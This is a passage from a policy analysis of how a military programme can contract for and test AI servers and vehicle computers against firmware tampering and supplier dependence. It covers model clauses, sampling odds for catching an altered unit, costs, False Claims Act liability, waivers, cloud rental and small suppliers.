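NVIDIA's denial may be accurate, but it covers only the product as it is today. NVIDIA could sign firmware next year that adds a shutdown function, under a new law or a court order, and every GPU that installed the update would then have one. The owner's best protection against a later addition is the approved baseline, although the owner may then have to choose between accepting an unwanted function and leaving a flaw unfixed. The baseline does not protect against a function already present at delivery.

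Beijing also opposes the American bills on commercial grounds. In July 2026 it condemned the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in discrediting American controls, but an Indian or Gulf defence ministry without that interest could reasonably ask NVIDIA the same technical questions.

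### Allied buyers and the lesson of the F-35

The best-known argument about a foreign off switch concerns the F-35 fighter. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, politicians in several European countries asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold them. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Swiss and Belgian officials said much the same about their own purchases, and nobody has published evidence to the contrary.

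A slower form of dependence is well documented. F-35 operators need American software updates, spare parts and mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Allied teams prepare much of the mission data in laboratories at an air base in Florida. Israel negotiated the freedom to add its own systems, which most other buyers do not have. The American military has a related problem with the manufacturer over the technical data needed to sustain the F-35. Section 154 of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns the government auditor's recommendations on that data.

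The foreign owner of an AI server is in a similar position. The server may have a secret shutdown command, but the owner can be much more certain that fixes, manifests, licences and replacement parts come from American companies under American law. A current dispute over SpaceX's Starshield satellite network shows how hard it can be to tell what a supplier has done. Newsroom America reports that Ukraine's president says curbs on the service are hampering drone defences, while SpaceX denies throttling it.

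Fleet Intelligence already affects buyers outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) points to consequences for NVIDIA's partners with operations abroad, particularly in Malaysia and Singapore. A defence ministry that rents GPUs from such a partner could find that the partner reports their location for American audits. The ministry should settle whether this will happen before it puts military work on the GPUs.

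An ally can get some protection through a government-to-government agreement that names who may stop support and how much notice they must give. Such an agreement can be broken, so the ally also needs to store firmware and spare boards that run it, and to measure how many months its servers can work without help from the United States. Adding a second American supplier would not extend that time much, because the same government could restrict both. Buying Chinese accelerators would only make the ally dependent on Beijing instead. For most allies, the realistic course is to keep a smaller model that can run on hardware they control more fully, and to reserve it for the tasks they cannot do without.

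## Writing the contract and testing the delivery: a worked purchase

The purchase in this section is fictional. An American programme buys 64 servers with eight GPUs each (512 GPUs in total) for a closed military network, and 200 small computers for vehicles. One integrator sells it everything, getting the GPUs from a chip maker that has no real competitor and the vehicle computers from a firm with 30 employees. At an assumed $400,000 per server and $5,000 per vehicle computer, the order costs $26.6 million.

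The programme also orders two extra servers and five extra vehicle computers for tests that may ruin them. Its staff pick the test units at random after everything has arrived, because a supplier that knew which machines would be tested could prepare them with special care.

### What real solicitations ask for

Public solicitations offer little wording to copy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024), for a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, limits power to 20 megawatts and calls for the whole machine to start within 30 minutes. On secure start-up, the bidder only "should describe how they will implement a Root of Trust". A bidder could answer that with a paragraph about UEFI Secure Boot. The document is more specific about support, calling for firmware updates throughout the warranty and maintenance period, four years of maintenance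 with an option for years five to eight, and two weeks' worth of spare parts on site.

In its requirements for a civilian sister machine, the US energy research computing centre NERSC (2024) asks about the root of trust in the same words. But it adds that any requirement in the final statement of work may become an acceptance test, and it ties payments to milestones. A programme can use this approach to turn a vague answer into a binding requirement by copying the winning bidder's description into the contract before signing.

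The Missile Defense Agency's *Solicitation, Offer, and Award* (2025), for a contract worth up to $151 billion, uses standard inspection clauses and leaves quality standards to each order. One clause lets a supplier, with permission, ship goods under its own signed certificate instead of having them inspected at the factory. The programme in this example should not give that permission.

The Golden Dome missile shield comes closest in the documents it requires. A July 2025 Pentagon memo with 18 cybersecurity requirements calls for a complete bill of materials that covers firmware, according to Greenberg Traurig. Eclypsium's *Golden Dome Requires Firmware Bills of Materials* quotes the memo as listing a separate "Firmware BOM". However, a list of firmware does not show that a device would reject an altered version.

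The U.S. Army's *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) ordered sample contract language within 90 days. More than a year later, *Army Directive 2025-26 (Supply Chain Risk Management for Weapon Systems)* (2025) told intelligence staff to help develop security wording for statements of work. No complete public model clause for AI server firmware seems to exist. The nearest thing to one is the NSA's advice that a contract should require every machine to pass an acceptance test.

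### The clauses and their tests

The Department of Defense tells buyers for national security systems to check before the award that no proposed product is on its restricted list. The programme should also make supply chain risk an evaluation factor, because under the Department of War's Part 240, officials can use their special power to exclude a risky supplier only if the specification, the evaluation or the contract includes a requirement on that risk.

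In the table, Annex A is the approved baseline. Annex B lists each piece of firmware, what checks it, what measures it and what should happen if a check fails. The periods and deadlines are examples.

| No. | Contract wording | Supplier's evidence | Acceptance test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier shall deliver each unit with a signed list of that unit's parts, including GPUs, switches, drives and network cards. | Platform certificate, or a signed list tied to the serial number; a signed record of later changes | Compare the list with every unit | Programme rejects the unit and may keep it as evidence; supplier replaces it within 30 days |
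| 2 | Each unit shall contain the firmware and settings in Annex A and no others. | SBOM, hash and build record for each image | Measure firmware and read settings on every unit | Supplier reinstalls under supervision; after a third failure, programme may reject the batch |
| 3 | Each component in Annex B shall refuse altered firmware and versions below its minimum, then act as Annex B states. | Test results and an independent review of the exact versions | On test units, alter each image, offer an old one and time the recovery | Programme accepts no unit of that model until the supplier corrects the design |
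| 4 | No unit shall contain a test key, a shared password or an open debug port. | List of certificates and fuse settings | Read both on every unit; connect a debugger to the test units | Supplier replaces the unit and explains the cause within 10 days |
| 5 | Each unit shall send fresh signed reports for the components in Annex B to the programme's verifier. | Reference values and device certificates | Attest every unit; replay an old report from a test unit | Programme pays nothing for the unit until it passes |
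| 6 | Units shall run without an outside connection or a licence that needs renewal. | List of licences and their terms | Run test units offline for 35 days, then with the clock five years ahead | Supplier provides a permanent licence free of charge |
| 7 | The supplier shall give 30 days' notice of every firmware change, and shall install nothing without written approval. | Release notes, new SBOM and new reference values | Ask for a trial notice; confirm that a test unit does not update itself | Supplier restores the old version and pays for new tests |
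| 8 | The supplier shall provide security fixes for all firmware for eight years, and two years' notice before support ends. | Written end date from each firmware maker | Compare the dates with the parts list | Supplier replaces the unsupported part |
| 9 | The supplier shall report an exploited flaw within 72 hours of learning of it, and any other critical flaw within 10 days. | Named contacts and a procedure | Report an invented flaw on a Saturday and time the reply | Agreed sum for each day of delay |
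| 10 | The supplier shall put clauses 1 to 9 into each subcontract for a part with firmware, and name the firms that write and sign it. | List of firms and signed extracts | Ask three firms of the programme's choice for their evidence | Supplier performs the missing duty itself or changes the subcontractor |
| 11 | The programme may inspect build, signing and custody records, and send cleared reviewers, on 10 days' notice. | Index of the records | Hold one audit before the first delivery | Programme withholds the last payment |
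| 12 | Failed parts that can store data shall stay with the programme, and each replacement shall meet clauses 1 to 5. | Certificate for each replacement | Rehearse the replacement of a drive and a GPU | Supplier replaces the part again at its own cost |
| 13 | An officer of the supplier shall certify clauses 1 to 5 for each delivery, and payment shall depend on this. | Certificate with serial numbers and hashes | Compare it with the test results | Refund, and referral to investigators if it looks false |

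Clause 12 conflicts with ordinary warranties, under which the maker usually wants the broken part back. A failed drive may still hold the AI model, so the programme should pay for the right to keep and destroy the drive. A failed GPU can go back if policy allows, after staff have removed its identity from the verifier's list. No part should go back if its failure might be a sign of tampering.

The programme also needs remedies it can use after delivery. Under the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. If staff find an altered chip two years later, the supplier could argue that a careful inspector would have seen it on arrival. The contract should therefore define any part or firmware that differs from the certified list as a hidden defect, no matter when it is found.

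Withholding part of the price is a faster remedy than suing the supplier. The programme could pay 80 per cent as units pass testing, 15 per cent after the whole system has run for 30 days, and the last 5 per cent ($1.33 million) once the supplier has delivered its first firmware update correctly.

### Why a sample misses one altered server

Inspectors usually test a sample. Common industrial tables suggest about 13 units from a batch of 64, which is reasonable for a soldering fault that affects many machines. But an intelligence service that wants one brigade's data needs to alter only one server. If inspectors choose *n* of the 64 at random, their chance of including that server is *n*/64, so a sample of 13 has a 20 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance they need

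*n* ≥ 0.95 × 64 = 60.8

which means 61 servers. At that point they may as well inspect the other three.

When several units are altered, the calculation changes. If *k* of *N* units are altered, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In a very large batch with 1 per cent altered, each unit chosen has a 99 per cent chance of being sound. The inspectors then need 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives *n* = 299.

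| Batch | Altered units | Units to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 servers | 1 | 61 |
| 512 GPUs | 1 | 487 |
| 200 vehicle computers | 1 | 190 |
| 200 vehicle computers | 2 | 155 |
| 200 vehicle computers | 20 | 27 |
| Very large | 1 per cent | 299 |

The sample size of 299 is for a batch of many thousands with hundreds of altered units. This order contains 264 machines, so a supplier who quotes that figure has not shown that a modest sample is enough here.

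All these numbers assume that inspecting an altered server always reveals the alteration. If a check catches only 90 per cent of altered servers, inspecting all 64 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a single altered one, and only a better check can raise that chance.

Checks of anything that can differ from one machine to the next must therefore cover every unit. In this purchase they are:

- the parts list, seals and serial numbers
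- firmware measurements and security settings
- installed keys and the state of the debug ports
- attestation to the programme's own verifier

Testing a sample of units is enough to answer questions about a design they all share, such as whether a GPU rejects altered firmware or a server recovers without a network. If two servers of the same model have drives from different makers, the sample has to include both kinds. Each firmware image needs only one SBOM analysis.

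Opening machines to look for added chips is difficult because an implant can differ from unit to unit, but taking apart 64 servers is slow and may damage them. If one of the 66 delivered servers contains an implant, opening the two test servers gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The programme must either accept most of that risk or pay to image every board. It can make such an attack less valuable at almost no cost by assigning servers to sites at random after delivery, so that nobody in the supply chain knows which server the brigade will get.

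The NSA accepts random sampling until a buyer has automated its tests, and wants every device tested after that. Sampling is sensible for a department that receives thousands of laptops, but the programme has only 264 machines and can test all of them from the first day.

### What the checks cost, and how much delay they cause

Suppliers do not publish prices for firmware change notices, eight-year support promises or audits by cleared reviewers, so the following figures are assumptions that a programme should replace with suppliers' quotes.

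| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two test servers | $400,000 each | $800,000 |
| Five test vehicle computers | $5,000 each | $25,000 |
| Checks on every unit | 3 hours per server and 1 per vehicle computer, at $100 an hour | $39,200 |
| Independent firmware test | One contract | $250,000 |
| Local verifier and key server | Equipment and set-up | $300,000 |
| Total | | $1,414,200 |

The total is about 5 per cent of the order. Apart from the small computers, the labour for inspecting every unit is by far the cheapest item, so cost is a poor reason to inspect only a sample here. The test servers are expensive, but the programme needs spare machines anyway to try out later firmware updates.

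Security requirements can also cause delay. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act directs the secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Congress also asked for requirements that let the department compare competing demands openly. This duty applies to the department's future rules, not to individual programmes, but a supplier may well cite it in negotiations.

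The best reply is a record of how long each requirement takes and which attack it stops. Checking every unit takes 392 hours of labour, or just under three weeks for four technicians, and the first servers can start work while the rest are still being checked. The 35-day offline run uses only test units, so it need not delay the fleet. Requiring GPUs that accept a government signing key could delay the project by years. The programme should therefore insist on the three weeks of checks and drop the GPU requirement, relying instead on blocked management links and its own approval of updates.

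### When a supplier's certificate is false

Clause 13 makes an officer sign for specific facts. If those facts are false, the company may be liable under the US False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an officer who signs without checking is also at risk. A false certification or an undisclosed vulnerability can be enough even without a breach, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*, which adds that whistleblowers increasingly start these cases.

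Most published settlements concern the contractor's own network. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over alleged failures to meet cybersecurity requirements in a defence contract (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, 2026, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*). The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) classes $972,628 of this as restitution, so the total is about 2.1 times the restitution. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 after government assessors scored it −170 on a scale from −203 to 110 (Justice Department, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*).

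The closest case to a server with false firmware documents involves Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors* describes Illumina's $9.8 million settlement in July 2025 over allegations that it sold machines with vulnerable software to the government and had no adequate system for finding and fixing the flaws. The case at least shows that the Justice Department will pursue a claim about a delivered product. However, these cases were settled, and no court ruled on whether the companies were liable.

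Liability can also extend to a company's owners and buyers. A private equity firm joined its contractor in a $1.75 million settlement, and both got credit for cooperating (Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* covers alleged conduct from before Nightwing bought the business. Since small hardware firms are often sold within eight years, the programme's contract should bind whoever buys the supplier.

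A fraud claim is easier to prove if the certificate lists 64 serial numbers and their firmware hashes, which can be compared with the machines, than if it says the servers "follow industry best practice". The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay. In a 2016 case, the US Supreme Court treated payment despite known violations as strong evidence that a requirement did not matter. A programme that quietly accepts servers without rollback protection may therefore weaken its own case later.

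Even a successful claim may recover less than a buyer expects. If a court valued the missing protection at 5 per cent of the servers' price, the loss would be $1.28 million and triple damages would be $3.84 million. The programme would still own 64 servers it could not trust. An ally that buys directly from the manufacturer should write an agreed sum into the contract instead.

### A sole supplier that refuses a clause

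Suppose the chip maker rejects three demands: 30 days' notice of firmware changes, audits of its signing records, and eight years of fixes. The programme's contract is with the integrator, which cannot force the chip maker to agree.

The notice clause is easy to settle. Describing a security fix a month before release could help attackers, and nothing installs without the programme's approval, so the programme can accept notice of such fixes on the day of release. For the audit, it could accept an independent reviewer's signed report on the exact firmware version, although it would learn little from the report about how the maker protects its signing key.

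Without a promise of eight years of fixes, the programme could be left with unsupported GPUs. The integrator could take on the financial risk by agreeing to replace them, but it would raise its price to cover this. The programme could also pay for the engineering work needed to provide fixes. NERSC expected to spend about 10 to 20 per cent of its system's price on a separate engineering contract, whose possible goals included better security. The same share of the 64 servers' price would be $2.6 million to $5.1 million. That could pay an integrator to improve a management controller, but it is unlikely to change the plans of a company that sells chips to the largest cloud providers. Several programmes or allies would have a better chance if they asked for the same clause together.

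Threatening to exclude the supplier is pointless if no one else makes a usable GPU. Before negotiations, the programme should decide which clauses it will not give up for each use. It might accept a five-year promise for servers that translate documents but refuse it for servers that select targets, even if that means running an older model on other hardware.

### Partial compliance and time-limited waivers

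The vehicle computers pass every test except one, because their camera controller does not check a signature before running firmware that the operating system loads into it. If the evaluation adds up points, a low price could offset this failure, so clauses 1 to 5 should be pass or fail, with exceptions only by written waiver.

The rules on banned telecommunications equipment provide a useful precedent. As the Department of War sets them out, the secretary can waive one of these bans case by case for a single one-year period. He must certify to Congress that mitigations are sufficient and that the department is removing the equipment. Defence contracting also has a precedent for substitutes, in a provision that has let bidders propose an "alternative but equally effective" measure in writing. A waiver for the camera could combine the two:

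| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Clause 3, for the camera controller only |
| Units | 200 vehicle computers, by serial number |
| Attack left open | Malware in the operating system can replace the camera's firmware |
| Compensating control | The signed start-up image contains the camera file's hash, and the computer refuses a file that does not match |
| Test | Alter the file on all five test units; no camera may start |
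| What the control misses | A change made after start-up |
| Approver | Authorising official |
| Expiry | 12 months after delivery, with no renewal |
| Way out | Supplier fits a controller that checks signatures; programme holds back $50,000 until it does |

A compensating control has to stop, or at least reveal, the same attack as the control it replaces. Guards at the vehicle depot, for example, would neither stop nor reveal malware that arrives on a maintenance laptop. A compensating control also needs its own acceptance test.

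The waiver needs to specify what happens if the supplier has not replaced the controller by the expiry date, after a year. The programme could disconnect the camera from the AI system or take the computers out of service. Without money for one of these, the waiver will probably become permanent. The programme cannot waive some requirements itself. For example, an exception to the NSA's rules on quantum-resistant signatures has to be granted through that policy's own process.

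A written waiver also helps the programme legally, because it shows that the programme knowingly accepted one specific failure. This makes it harder for the supplier to argue that the programme did not care about the rest.

### Renting the same GPUs from a cloud provider

If the programme rented 512 GPUs instead, its staff would never open a crate or connect a debugger. The results of a test at the start of the contract would also go out of date. If the provider replaced three of the 64 servers each month, more than half of the original machines could be gone within a year.

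The contract therefore has to move the acceptance test to every start-up. Four clauses do most of the work:

- The programme's work runs only on machines reserved for it.
- Each machine attests to the programme's verifier before the programme's key server releases the model.
- The provider supplies reference values 14 days before a firmware change, or on the day of release for an urgent fix, and keeps enough machines on the old version for the programme to test the new one.
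- The programme pays nothing for hours in which a machine fails attestation, and can leave without a fee if failures continue.

The provider will probably resist the third clause because keeping old firmware for one customer complicates its operations. A shorter overlap of perhaps three days is a reasonable compromise if the programme has automated its tests.

Public rules help only a little. Section 1513 covers companies that host AI for the department, so its future framework should apply to the provider. But AFCEA's *The U.S. Army Signs Software Bill of Materials* reported that the army's SBOM policy gives no guidance for cloud services "at this time", so a programme that wants parts lists from a provider has to negotiate for them.

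Attestation cannot fully replace physical inspection, because the provider's employees have the access needed for the published attacks on processor keys. An outside auditor can check who enters the building, but a programme that cannot accept the risk of a dishonest technician should own its machines, even if it keeps them on the provider's premises.

### Small firms that cannot bear the cost

The 30-person firm faces a different problem, the cost of certification. The US Small Business Administration estimates that third-party certification under the suspended CMMC scheme can cost a small firm about $593,800 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026), which is 59 per cent of the $1 million the programme is paying for all 200 vehicle computers. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the total cost to small businesses at over $7 billion. According to the suspension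 memo, quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, new and small firms are opting out of defence contracts.

Relying on the firm's own word is cheaper but gives weak assurance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* cites a 2022 inspector general's review of 10 research contractors, which found that all 10 had violated the standards. During the CMMC pause, the department is using self-assessments and government-led checks, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

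For firmware, the programme can avoid much of this problem by testing the product itself. Checking all 200 computers takes 200 hours, or $20,000 at the assumed rate, and gives better evidence about those computers than a certificate for the firm's office network would. The programme could also lend the firm a signing service, provide document templates and accept test results from other military customers. These measures cost the government less than losing a useful supplier.

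The firm still has to protect its design files, and some product requirements should not depend on its size. A drone or vehicle computer with an open debug port is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. Signature checks, unique keys and closed ports are mostly design choices, and they cost far less if the firm plans for them from the start.

An eight-year support promise is harder, because the firm may not exist in eight years. The integrator can guarantee the support, and the firm can place its source code, build tools and a signing key for this product in escrow. The programme could also buy 20 spare computers for $100,000 and store them with the final tested firmware. The spares would keep vehicles running through ordinary breakdowns, but fixing a serious new flaw would still require an engineer who understands the code. The escrow agreement should therefore include a paid rehearsal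 in which someone outside the firm builds, signs and installs a fix.
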